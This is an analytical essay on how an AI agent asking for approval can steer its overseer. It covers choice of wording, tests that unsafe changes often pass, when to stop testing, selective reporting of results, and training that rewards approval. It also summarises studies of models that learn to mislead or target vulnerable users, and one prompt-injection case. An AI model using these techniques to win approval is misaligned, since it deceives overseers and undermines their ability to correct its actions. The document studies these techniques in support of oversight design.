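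Thaler and Sunstein's evidence on defaults shows how much the arrangement of a choice can matter. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found that initial enrolment in a retirement savings plan rose from 49% to 86% when employees were enrolled automatically unless they opted out. If automatic enrolment put nobody off, 49% would have joined under either rule, 14% would have stayed out under either, and 37% would have followed whichever default applied. When everyone had to make an explicit choice, enrolment was between the two rates. Thaler and Sunstein regard requiring a choice as another option for the employer, not a neutral one, because many employees would prefer not to have to choose. For the same reason, an agent's refusal to act until it gets a reply is not a neutral default.

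They also point out that an employer can't find the right starting point by asking what people choose, because their choices often depend on it. In some cases, though, most people would choose the same option whatever the starting point, and the employer can follow the majority. Sunstein (2024) would judge these interventions by whether people are better off in their own view. He acknowledges that if an intervention changes what people like, it is unclear whether to use their view from before or after it.

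The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch replied that unavoidable influence does not license deliberate steering. *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (Collins, 2018) quotes their essay at length. They concede that shaping a choice must be permissible when nobody can avoid it. But they think that calculated shaping "imposes the will of one agent on another", even if the person would otherwise have been just as subject to flawed reasoning. A speaker who offers facts and valid arguments may succeed because of a soft smile, but that is very different from setting out to exploit the listener's inattention or fear of loss. On this view, the database agent is not at fault for picking some phrase to describe the deletion, but it is at fault if it picks "remove an unreferenced column" in order to get a yes.

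*In Defense of Intentionally Shaping People's Choices* (Pedersen, 2022) disagrees. Pedersen argues that people who arrange choices will contribute to the result anyway, so they may consider which result they are contributing to, and that this decision is often legitimately theirs to make. The argument is more convincing for a cafeteria than for an agent that needs approval, because a cafeteria's managers have some say over what it promotes. The agent asks because the decision belongs to the overseer, so if it claims a say in her answer, it takes back part of the decision it was supposed to leave to her.

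Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, challenge the distinction between deliberate and accidental influence. They imagine an expert cafeteria manager who can predict what customers will choose under every possible layout. Even if she leaves the food where it is, she knows the result, so she can't avoid controlling it. By contrast, a novice who knows the effect of only one layout could decline to use it. Ivanković and Moles conclude that customers may object to which foods the expert promotes, but not merely to her arranging them with an effect in mind.

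The argument becomes stronger as agents get better at predicting their overseers. Suppose an agent correctly predicts that its standard wording will get a yes and that a more explicit wording will get a no. Being standard is then not enough to justify the standard wording.

Choosing the wording at random would prevent steering, but the answer would depend on chance. Ivanković and Moles also note that a truly random arrangement might be harmful, and that anyone who first rules out harmful arrangements is again making a choice. If the database agent tossed a coin between a clear warning and a vague one, it would send the vague one half the time.

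An agent that can predict every answer could still send the most accurate description of the deletion, whatever reply it expects. Hausman and Welch would see a large difference between this agent and one that picks whichever wording gets a yes. Ivanković and Moles suspect that the difference between intending an effect and foreseeing it matters much less when the prediction is reliable.

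## How true statements can steer a decision

Framing affects people partly because they react differently to equivalent descriptions. An overseer who was immune to wording and updated her beliefs perfectly would not have that problem, but an agent could still steer her without telling her anything false, by choosing what to find out before it asks.

Economists call this Bayesian persuasion. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) introduce it in *Bayesian Persuasion* with a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants just verdicts. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report the full outcome. The judge knows how he designed the investigation and that he designed it to win convictions. Both know that only 30% of defendants are guilty, yet he can get her to convict 60% of defendants.

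### A test designed to win approval

The same numbers work for a request for approval. Suppose the database agent has written a change to the billing code and scores higher if the engineer approves it. The agent and the engineer both think there is a 30% chance that the change is safe. The engineer considers approving an unsafe change exactly as bad as refusing a safe one, so she approves if the probability that it is safe is at least 50%. They then proceed as follows:

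1. The agent chooses a test. The engineer knows how often safe changes pass it and how often unsafe ones do.
2. The agent runs the test and truthfully reports the result.
3. The engineer updates her belief with Bayes' rule, then approves or refuses.

If the agent runs no test, the engineer refuses. If it runs a perfect test, she approves only the safe changes, which are 30% of the total. The agent gets the most approvals with a test that every safe change passes and that unsafe changes pass with probability 3/7. Out of 100 changes, all 30 safe ones pass, and so do 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. Half of the 60 changes that pass are safe, which is just enough for her to approve them. The 40 that fail are all unsafe, and she refuses them.

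| Test | Approvals per 100 changes | Correct decisions per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70 |
| Perfect | 30 | 100 |
| The agent's choice | 60 | 70 |

The agent hasn't made the engineer more optimistic on average. She ends up with a belief of 0.5 in 60% of cases and 0 in the other 40%, and

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3,

which is her prior. Bayes' rule guarantees this for any test whose error rates she knows. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that it is also the only restriction: if a set of posterior beliefs averages out to the prior, some test produces it. The agent gains because the engineer would refuse at 0.3 anyway. Lowering her belief to 0 in some cases costs it nothing, and allows it to raise her belief to 0.5 in the others.

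The engineer is right 70% of the time, the same as if she refused everything. Someone who knows how a test works and updates correctly can't do worse on average by seeing the result. But a perfect test would have made all her decisions correct, and the agent chose one that didn't make them any more accurate.

### How much the agent can gain

Let *v*(μ) be the agent's payoff when the engineer thinks the change is safe with probability μ. Here *v*(μ) is 0 if μ is below 0.5 and 1 otherwise. A test gives each posterior belief μ some probability τ(μ). If the prior is μ₀, the best the agent can do is

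*V*(μ₀) = max Σ τ(μ) × *v*(μ), subject to Σ τ(μ) × μ = μ₀.

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that *V* is the concave envelope of *v*, the lowest curve that never bends upwards and never falls below *v*. It looks like a string stretched tightly over the graph of *v*. In this example the string rises in a straight line from 0 at μ = 0 to 1 at μ = 0.5 and is flat after that, so *V*(0.3) = 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. The ends of the sloping piece, μ = 0 and μ = 0.5, are the two beliefs that the best test produces.

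If the engineer approves at some other threshold *t*, and her prior is below it, the agent can win approval with probability μ₀ / *t*. With a prior of 0.3, this gives:

| Engineer approves at | Changes approved | Unsafe changes that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 75% | 64% |
| 50% | 60% | 43% |
| 95% | 32% | 2% |

An engineer who insists on 95% is hard to steer this way, because the agent can win her approval only slightly more often than the 30% of the time a perfect test would. This is reassuring for irreversible actions, where overseers should have high thresholds. The lenient engineer in the top row has preferences closer to the agent's, but she gets the least informative test. Kamenica and Gentzkow find more generally that bringing the two sides' preferences closer together can reduce how much the receiver learns.

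The agent's advantage also depends on the engineer's answer being all or nothing. Suppose she instead released the change to a share of customers equal to her probability that it was safe, and the agent's payoff was that share. Then *v*(μ) = μ, which is already a straight line, so every test would give the agent the same expected payoff of 0.3.

### Steering by choosing when to ask

An agent that can't design its tests may still be able to choose when to stop testing. In *A Theory of Influence* (2005), later published as *Influence through ignorance* (2007), Brocas and Carrillo study a leader who gathers evidence in public and a decision-maker who sees all of it. In their main example, a committee chair can either let a discussion continue or call a vote. The chair knows nothing the members don't, but can call the vote when opinion favours the outcome the chair wants.

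Suppose the database agent runs one small test after another and shows the engineer every result. It asks for approval as soon as her belief reaches 0.5, and gives up only when the change is almost certainly unsafe. If evidence arrives in small enough pieces, the probability that a belief starting at *p* reaches an upper limit *p*H before a lower limit *p*L is

(*p* − *p*L) / (*p*H − *p*L).

With limits of 0 and 0.5, the probability of approval is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. An unsafe change reaches 0.5 with probability 3/7, the same as when the agent designed a single test. An agent that gave up at 0.1 would get approval only half the time, so it has a better chance if it keeps going after bad results.

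If each test moves the engineer's belief by a large step, the agent does slightly worse. Suppose safe changes pass each test 60% of the time and unsafe ones 40%. A pass multiplies the odds that the change is safe by 1.5, and a failure divides them by 1.5. Starting from 30%, her belief is 39% when passes outnumber failures by one, 49% when they lead by two, and 59% when they lead by three, so the agent has to wait for a lead of three. Safe changes always reach that lead eventually, and unsafe ones reach it with probability (2/3)³, or about 30%. She approves 51% of changes instead of 60%, because the last step overshoots the threshold.

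The engineer can't protect herself by being suspicious of when the agent stopped looking for evidence. She has seen all the evidence it has, so a belief of 0.5 is correct whatever its reason for stopping. Brocas and Carrillo emphasise that refusing to share information reveals something about it, whereas choosing not to look for more reveals nothing when both sides know the same things.

But she could investigate for herself. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to her, and a full review, which would settle the matter, costs 0.1. She will do the review whenever her chance of being wrong exceeds 10%. To win approval without a review, the agent has to keep testing until her belief reaches 0.9, which happens with probability 0.3 / 0.9, or one in three. Across all cases, she is then right about 97% of the time and never has to do the review. Brocas and Carrillo prove a similar result for their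 own model, in which the leader's influence shrinks as the decision-maker's costs fall and disappears only if investigating is free. According to USC, where both worked, the published article also finds that competition between sources of information weakens the leader's influence and can eliminate it.

The overseer also gains if she can send the agent away to do more tests. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, model a company that pays for research, publishes the results and wants a regulator to approve its product. They compare three arrangements:

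- **The company may apply only once, and the regulator must then decide.** The company applies as soon as the regulator is just willing to approve. As the costs of research and delay approach zero, it does as well as Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, even though it never commits to a test in advance.
- **The regulator may ask for more evidence.** She holds out for a higher probability that the product is good.
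- **The regulator may also fix a standard before research starts.** If research and delay cost nothing, she can make the company reveal everything.

Early in the twentieth century, American drug companies could largely decide for themselves when to bring a drug to market. After Elixir Sulfanilamide killed about 106 people, a 1938 law required companies to submit safety data before selling a drug, and the Food and Drug Administration gradually gained the power to demand more. Amendments in 1962 moved the agency towards setting standards in advance.

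When research is expensive, a stricter standard makes the company give up sooner, so more good products never reach approval. For this reason, a regulator who can commit to a standard chooses a lower one than she would apply if she decided as the evidence came in. Henry and Ottaviani find that society can do better with the single application if research or delay is expensive enough. An engineer who demands near-certainty from an agent with a limited computing budget may likewise lose many useful changes.

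### Tests that the overseer can't see

So far the engineer has known about every test, but in practice a coding agent could run several and mention only one that passed. Drug companies do something similar. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, cite a finding that only about 41% of the clinical trials due to report results to the American regulator in 2018 and 2019 met the one-year deadline.

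An engineer who suspects hidden failures should discount a reported pass, but this need not reduce the agent's influence. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, Arieli and Stewart (2025) study a sender who runs a random number of private tests and chooses which genuine results to report. The receiver doesn't know how many tests the sender could run. If the sender can always run at least one and cares only about the receiver's decision, there is an equilibrium (neither side could gain by changing its behaviour alone) in which the sender does as well as if it had committed to a single public test.

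The sender compensates for the suspicion that it ran several tests by using a stricter test. Suppose the database agent can always run one test, and after each test has a 50% chance of being able to run another. It repeats a test that all safe changes pass and that unsafe changes pass with probability 3/11, instead of 3/7. If it gets any passes, it reports one of them. If the engineer assumed the agent had run the test only once, a pass would raise her belief that the change is safe to 61%. She knows it may have had several attempts, so her belief rises only to 50%. Unsafe changes still get at least one pass 3/7 of the time, and the agent still gets approval 60% of the time.

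Hidden tests can hurt the agent when the engineer has more than two possible answers. Dai and colleagues study a sender, here the agent, who commits to one public test and may then run private ones. Their example has three actions, worth 0, 2 and 3 to the sender, which here could be refusal, a limited trial and a full release. The engineer allows a trial if she thinks the probability that the change is safe is at least 1/3, and a full release if it is at least 2/3. If her prior is 0.3, the agent's best public test would move her belief to either 0 or 1/3, and she would allow a trial 90% of the time.

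But once it had the trial, the agent would want to run a conclusive private test and report the result only if the change was safe. An engineer who suspected this would take the lack of a second report as bad news. Her belief that the change was safe would fall below 1/3, and she would refuse even the trial. Dai and colleagues prove that if the receiver is unsure enough about how many extra tests the sender can run, the sender can't get its full payoff in a case like this. The problem doesn't arise when the engineer can only say yes or no, because the agent already has its approval after a pass, and no further test could help after a failure.

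### When silence counts as bad news

Suspicion can be much more powerful when the agent already knows the facts and can prove them. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that a seller who can't lie about a product may end up revealing everything. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) imagines a salesman who can report or conceal any of his data but can't misreport it. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can tell when he is withholding something, she assumes it is very unfavourable, so his best response is to disclose everything.

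Economists call the process unravelling. Suppose every change has a safety score from 1 to 5, with each score equally likely. The agent knows the score, and the engineer gives the agent more access to the company's systems when she believes the score is higher.

1. If the agent never revealed the score, she would assume the average, 3. The agent would therefore do better to reveal a 4 or a 5.
2. Silence would then mean a score of 1, 2 or 3, which averages 2, so the agent would reveal a 3.
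3. Silence would now mean 1 or 2, which averages 1.5, so it would reveal a 2.
4. Only a score of 1 is left, so silence tells her the score as clearly as a report would.

This depends on the receiver being sceptical enough. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) found that people in laboratory versions of the game were not sceptical enough.

Unravelling can also stop early if the receiver has only a few possible answers. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, point out that a seller with an excellent product gains nothing by distinguishing it from a slightly worse one if the buyer would buy either. Suppose the engineer approves a change whenever its expected score is at least 3.5. If she knew every score, she would approve only a 4 or a 5, which is 40% of changes. But the agent can report "the score is at least 2" whenever this is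 true, which excludes only a 1. The average of 2, 3, 4 and 5 is 3.5, so she approves 80% of changes. The agent has no reason to be more precise when the score is 5, because she already approves the change.

This trick fails in the original example, where a change is either safe or unsafe. An agent that knew which it was could prove that a safe change was safe, but could only say that an unsafe one was unsafe or say something vague. A sceptical engineer would therefore approve only the 30 safe changes. To get 60 approvals, the agent needs the engineer to approve unsafe changes some of the time, and Titova and Zhang show that facts alone can't provide this randomness when the agent already knows the answer.

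An agent can have more influence over a decision if it doesn't know the answer. Brocas and Carrillo consider a leader who gathers evidence privately and then decides what to share. The leader has to share whatever it has found because others would be sceptical if it withheld anything, but it still benefits from stopping its search at the right moment. Similarly, an engineer can treat a missing test result as bad news if she knows that the agent has it, but her scepticism does not make the agent run the test.

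### When the overseer doesn't know what the agent knows

Scepticism works less well when silence may have an innocent explanation. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied managers who may or may not have private information about their firms. Investors can't tell whether a silent manager is ignorant or hiding something. In equilibrium, managers disclose good news and withhold bad news.

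In the example with five scores, suppose there is only a 50% chance that the agent has measured the score, and it has no way to prove that it hasn't. If it stays silent whenever it finds a 1 or a 2, the engineer's best estimate after silence is

(0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (1 + 2) / 5) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 2/5) = 2.57.

The numerator adds up the scores for each possible reason for silence, weighted by probability, and the denominator is the total probability of silence. An agent gains by hiding a score of 1 or 2 but does better to report a 3, so unravelling stops there. If there were a 90% chance that the agent had measured the score, it would hide only a 1, and the engineer's estimate after silence would fall to 1.71.

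Overseers often can't tell whether an AI agent left out a fact or never found it. For example, an agent might ask an engineer for permission to delete a discount column and mention only its code search. It may have found suspicious reads in the access log and left them out, or it may never have opened the log. The engineer could find out whether it did from a record of the files it opened, if she had time to check.

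### When the overseer can't read everything

Full disclosure also doesn't help an overseer much if she has no time to read it. If the agent sends a summary instead, she can't treat every omission as a sign of bad news, because any summary short enough to read leaves almost everything out.

Suppose the agent has run ten independent tests and the engineer will read one result. A safe change passes each test 90% of the time, and an unsafe one 30% of the time. If the result is chosen at random and is a pass, she should raise her belief that the change is safe from 30% to 56% and approve it. But the agent can choose which result to show her, and about 97% of unsafe changes pass at least one of the ten tests. If she knows that the agent shows a pass whenever it has one, seeing a pass raises her belief only to about 31%, and she refuses.

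If she wrongly takes the pass for a random sample, she approves about 98% of changes and is right only 32% of the time, less than half as often as if she refused everything. The earlier guarantee that information could not make her worse off on average depended on her interpreting it correctly. The suspicious engineer is right 70% of the time, but with all ten results she could have been almost certain whether the change was safe.

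*Communicating with Anecdotes* (2022) examines a related problem, in which the sender wants both to inform the receiver and to persuade her. Even a small desire to persuade can cause a large loss of information if the sender can't commit to a rule for choosing what to send. This matters for AI agents because developers may make an agent mostly helpful without entirely removing its preference for approval.

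### Which assumptions fit AI agents

The theory assumes a sender who wants a particular answer whatever the truth is. An agent that completely shared the engineer's aims would run the most informative test its resources allowed. Developers try to build such agents, but an agent that scores higher when people approve its work has a reason to prefer tests that unsafe changes often pass. Training could also favour such tests without the agent planning to influence anyone.

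The assumption of commitment fits some agents fairly well. An engineer can often read a test's code before she sees the result, and logs can show how many times the agent ran it. Kamenica and Gentzkow add that a sender's reputation can serve as an informal commitment. Thousands of copies of an agent may behave in much the same way, so a company could measure how often the changes the copies recommend turn out to be unsafe. Where commitment is missing, the results for a single public test still give an upper limit on the sender's gain. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other way of communicating would gain the sender more, as long as the receiver still applies Bayes' rule correctly.

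An overseer needs to know the agent's incentives mainly when the agent can withhold results. If she sees every result and knows the error rates, she can calculate the correct probability without knowing those incentives. But if the agent can choose which results to report, she has to know how it chooses. Overseers of AI agents seldom know this, since even developers can't reliably determine a model's goals.

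The least realistic assumption is that the receiver is Bayesian, even if one ignores the effects of wording. The engineer has to know that unsafe changes pass the agent's test 43% of the time, and few people could give such a figure for their own test suites. If she thought it was 10%, a pass would raise her belief to 81%, and she would approve with much more confidence than she should. An agent that knew about her mistake could switch to a test that every change passes. She would then approve every change and be right only 30% of the time.

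### Language models as persuaders

Researchers have begun to train language models for the sender's role. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) describes small models trained by reinforcement learning, on about 2,700 examples, to persuade another small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They became significantly more persuasive, and they also did better with two receivers from other developers that were not used in training, so they hadn't simply learned one model's weaknesses. Their messages became more informative and better calibrated, as Bayesian persuasion would predict. The leading models of the time were still more persuasive.

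The experiment shows that a model can learn to select information strategically if training rewards it for persuading. The receivers were also language models, which may not update their beliefs as the theory requires, so the same messages might work better or worse on an engineer.

Starace (2026), in *Which Truths to Tell*, tested a more hostile use of true statements in a text-based dungeon game. Language models played characters with different beliefs and motives, such as gaining wealth or avoiding risk. An adversary inferred each character's motives from its behaviour and sent it messages meant to mislead it. Over 2,880 games, these messages reduced the share in which the targets performed well from 71.6% to 57.8%. Of the successful deceptions, 10.5% included a fabricated claim and 88.5% used true statements with misleading emphasis, so checking each statement for truth would have missed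 most of them.

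## What experiments show about AI systems shifting people's answers

Few experiments have varied how an agent asks people for approval. Two from 2026 come close, with 193 participants in total, but neither let an agent choose its own query. Most of the evidence comes from studies in which tens of thousands of people talked to chatbots instructed to change their opinions, usually about politics. These studies show how AI systems can affect people's answers in general, but only indirectly how an agent's query affects its overseer's answer.

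### Approval requests

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied requests that look harmless on their own. In their example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary.

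Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces:

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a log of every step in order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
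| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last two interfaces contained the same facts, so the difference of about 8 percentage points between them is an effect of framing. With only 20 people per interface, though, the data are consistent with anything from a 20-point fall to a 4-point rise. Adding the facts had a larger effect, a fall from 55.0% to 32.5%. If the groups were otherwise alike, an agent could have determined the answer to at least 31% of the unsafe requests by choosing between the barest and clearest versions. The people who saw only a short description were also worse at judging how likely they were to be right.

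Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, varied how the permission system worked while keeping the description of each action the same. In the study, 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to approve every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and participants decided on the rest. People in the third group first set their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

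When the assistant asked about one of the seven excessive actions, the first group approved 40% of the time, the second 46% and the third 67%. For reading private messages, the figures were 35%, 43% and 74%. The assistant never asked people who had chosen "never", so those it did ask in the third group may have been more permissive to begin with. That can't explain the whole difference, because even when the actions that the rules settled automatically are included, 60% of excessive actions went ahead in the third group, compared with 40% in the first.

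Yan didn't test the three systems' features separately, so it isn't clear which one made people more willing to approve. Yan also added people to the third group after the initial random assignment. But participants felt equally in control under all three systems, including the one in which they stopped the fewest excessive actions.

Overseers may hardly read a request before answering it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said that how closely they watched their agents depended on how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, how much time they had and how tired they were. These are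 self-reports, but they suggest that when an agent asks affects the answer.

### Advice, summaries and interviews

People seldom notice when an AI system is misleading them. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. For example, a hidden note in one applicant's CV changed how a recruitment agent ranked the candidates. The researchers then asked whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual. Among people who had seen only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% answered "yes" or "unsure". When an alert interrupted people at the suspicious output, 25.0% did.

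Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, measured how far a chatbot with hidden aims can shift people's beliefs. In the experiment, 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice, such as how to manage their money, while it secretly promoted a harmful view, such as a preference for high-risk investments. Belief in that view rose by an average of 15.3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. In a second group, who saw labels exposing the chatbot's tactics and hidden aims during the conversation, belief rose by only 3.3 points. People who saw the labels rated the advice 5.6 out of 7 for bias, compared with 4.3 among those who didn't.

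The 15.3-point shift probably overstates the effect of manipulation. Nobody talked to an honest chatbot for comparison, and an honest conversation might also have changed some minds. Participants also discussed claims they had rated low and felt unsure about, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people answer again. The 12-point difference between the groups is better evidence, but it measures the effect of the labels.

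A slanted summary can influence people without a conversation. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people looked at mock search results on publicly debated topics. Some pages included an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms. People who saw a summary had attitudes, intentions and policy preferences closer to its position than people who saw none. The database agent is in a similar position when it summarises thousands of lines of an access log. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the facts in a summary from that of their presentation.

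There is less evidence about AI systems that interview people. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of involving 746 people in dividing a budget for AI safety. In two, an AI interviewed participants and then either represented their views or wrote the policy itself. In the third, participants joined a discussion with AI agents. Participants' own views changed in all three, and changed more when they joined the discussion themselves than when an agent spoke for them. The comparison does not show how much the interviewer's questions contributed to these changes.

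An AI system that controls what people see can also help them. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes two studies in which a trained system chose when to show people extra information before they made a decision. This approach could lead to better decisions than letting people choose when to see the information, although the advantage varied between tasks. People may have followed the information less closely when they hadn't asked for it.

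### Whether facts or framing have more effect

The largest persuasion experiments compared chatbots that relied on facts with chatbots that used other techniques. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked 76,977 British adults to rate a political statement before and after a conversation with one of 19 language models. The researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight strategies. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points out of 100, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, worked less well than the basic instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual added only about 0.4 points.

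When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But false claims did not seem to make it more persuasive, since another model was no more convincing when told to invent information. Persuasion increased by about 0.3 points for each additional checkable claim. The strategies also differed in other ways, so the extra claims may not have caused the increase.

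*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) later tested the same explanation more directly, comparing AI systems with human persuaders in conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems moved opinion by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did. When the researchers restricted an AI system to messages of human length, sent at human speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. People were poor at spotting false claims, and their sense that a persuader had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

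Persuasion also affected what people did. In one of these experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a chat about something else, while talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence.

These results apply only partly to a request for approval, which is usually a single message rather than a conversation of several minutes. In the 2025 experiments, talking to GPT-4o was 41%, or 2.9 points, more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, which implies that the message alone moved opinion by about 7 points. A shift of that size would change an overseer's decision only if the overseer was already almost evenly split between approving and refusing.

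In the 2026 experiments, the AI systems' effect on opinion also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. But fading offers little protection when an agent asks to delete a column, because the engineer has to agree only once.

### How training on approval can teach steering

Most of these systems influenced people because researchers had told them to. An agent could also learn to influence people without anyone intending it. Developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes the model produce more of the kinds they rate highly. The ratings measure whether people approved of an output, which may differ from whether it was correct.

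Suppose the database agent writes "remove an unreferenced column" in 1% of its queries and "permanently delete" in the rest. Engineers approve 60% of the first kind and 50% of the second, and training rewards approval. In a simple model of learning, the odds that the agent uses the first wording after *n* rounds are

initial odds × e^(η × *n* × (0.6 − 0.5)),

where η is the learning rate. If η is 1, the first wording makes up 60% of queries after 50 rounds and more than 99% after 100. The agent doesn't need a plan to influence engineers or any understanding of why the wording works. (Whether this counts as intending the effect is a separate question.)

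In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback made models more convincing without making them better at the tasks. People had three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. After the training, the rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on a reading task and 18% on a programming task.

In later experiments in 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues deliberately selected replies for persuasiveness. They trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change someone's mind. Chatbots then wrote at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one the model scored highest. This made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive. It also lowered the share of their claims that were accurate by 2.2 percentage points, although the researchers had not selected for inaccuracy.

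### Results from simulated users

Many experiments use language models to play the users, partly because this is cheap and partly to avoid manipulating real people. But simulated people can react differently from real ones, particularly to wording. In *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), lightly rewording partisan news clearly affected simulated readers but had no effect on human readers. Deeper changes did affect people, but their effect on how biased the news seemed was still larger among simulated readers.

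In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate users to get good ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving well towards everyone else. If agents learned to treat overseers this way, a company that checked a random sample of queries could easily miss the manipulation.

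*Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (Pi, Becker and Bettison, 2025) tested AI assistants that were told to lead simulated users towards bad decisions. Assistants that could plan ahead and had one extra exchange with the user succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 15% without the extra exchange. This was a small hackathon project, and nobody has shown that the same numbers hold for people.

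In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), the approver was itself an AI agent. It approved 27% of the time when the agent trying to deceive it made no false claim, and 40% to 44% of the time when that agent made one. The deceiving agents chose when to lie, so the conversations with false claims may have differed from the rest in other ways.

### Measuring the listener's error

Counting false statements would have missed most of the deceptions in Starace's dungeon game. In October 2025, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, proposed a measure called belief misalignment, which scores a dialogue by how much less accurate it leaves the listener's beliefs. The researchers list the relevant facts, giving each one a value φ*i* of 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. They then estimate the probability the listener gives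 to each fact before the dialogue, *b*₀,*i*, and after the speaker's *n* messages, *b*n,*i*. The score is

(Σ |φ*i* − *b*n,*i*| − Σ |φ*i* − *b*₀,*i*|) / *n*.

Suppose a billing system uses the old discount column and there is no recent backup. The engineer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that something uses the column and a 50% chance that a backup exists. The agent sends her two true messages, one saying that a code search found no references and the other that restoring a table from a backup usually takes less than an hour. Her estimates change to 2% and 80%. Her total error rises from 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 to 0.98 + 0.8 = 1.78, so the score is 0.38 / 2 = 0.19, whereas a count of false statements would be zero.

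Abdulhai and colleagues tested the belief misalignment measure on dialogues between language models, using another model to estimate the listener's beliefs. Twenty people rated how deceptive 60 of the dialogues were. Their ratings correlated more strongly with belief misalignment (0.79) than with the number of false statements (0.61). The measure therefore matches human judgements of deception fairly well, but it was tested only on simulated listeners.

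The researchers also compared models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant and often includes human feedback. When a large Llama model played someone trying to sell a house, instruction tuning raised its score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, from 0.20 to 0.67. When it gave nutrition advice, the score fell from 0.52 to 0.33. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on human approval, because the untuned model may have been too bad at selling to mislead anyone.

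The measure has some drawbacks for judging an agent's queries. An agent that has done only a code search and reports the result truthfully still gets a bad score if the column turns out to be in use. An agent that knows there is no backup but lets the engineer go on believing there is one scores zero. The total can also hide a serious error, because an agent could correct several unimportant beliefs while misleading her about the one that decides her answer.

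It also does not detect influence that leaves the engineer's beliefs unchanged, such as the effect of asking late on a Friday. Detecting that requires comparing the answers the engineer would give under different conditions.

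## Comparing the answer with what it would otherwise have been

One way to define a distorting query is as one that moves the overseer's answer away from a baseline, here the answer she would have given without the agent's influence. This definition doesn't require deciding which answer is correct or what the agent intended, but it does require choosing the baseline. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) points out that anyone who says an AI system influenced a person must answer the question "relative to what?"

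The natural way to judge a video recommender's influence is to compare what the viewer comes to like with what they would have come to like without it. This comparison is harder to make for an agent's question, because if the agent doesn't ask, the overseer gives no answer.

### Three substitutes for the missing answer

Designers could compare the overseer's answer with the decision she would have made if the agent had never raised the matter. They could also compare it with her answer to a standard form written in advance by someone other than the agent, or with the average of her answers to all the queries the agent was permitted to send.

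These baselines can give different results. Suppose the database agent may ask about the discount column in five ways. The engineer would approve the deletion 95% of the time if the agent asked to "remove" the column, 90% if it asked to "drop" it, 40% if it used the company's standard form, and 25% if it first mentioned the 4,000 customers. She would approve it 50% of the time in response to the fifth query, which is the one the agent actually sends. She has never noticed the column, so without a query she would have left it alone.

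| Baseline | Chance of deletion | Effect of the actual query |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted decision | 0% | 50 points towards deletion |
| Standard form | 40% | 10 points towards deletion |
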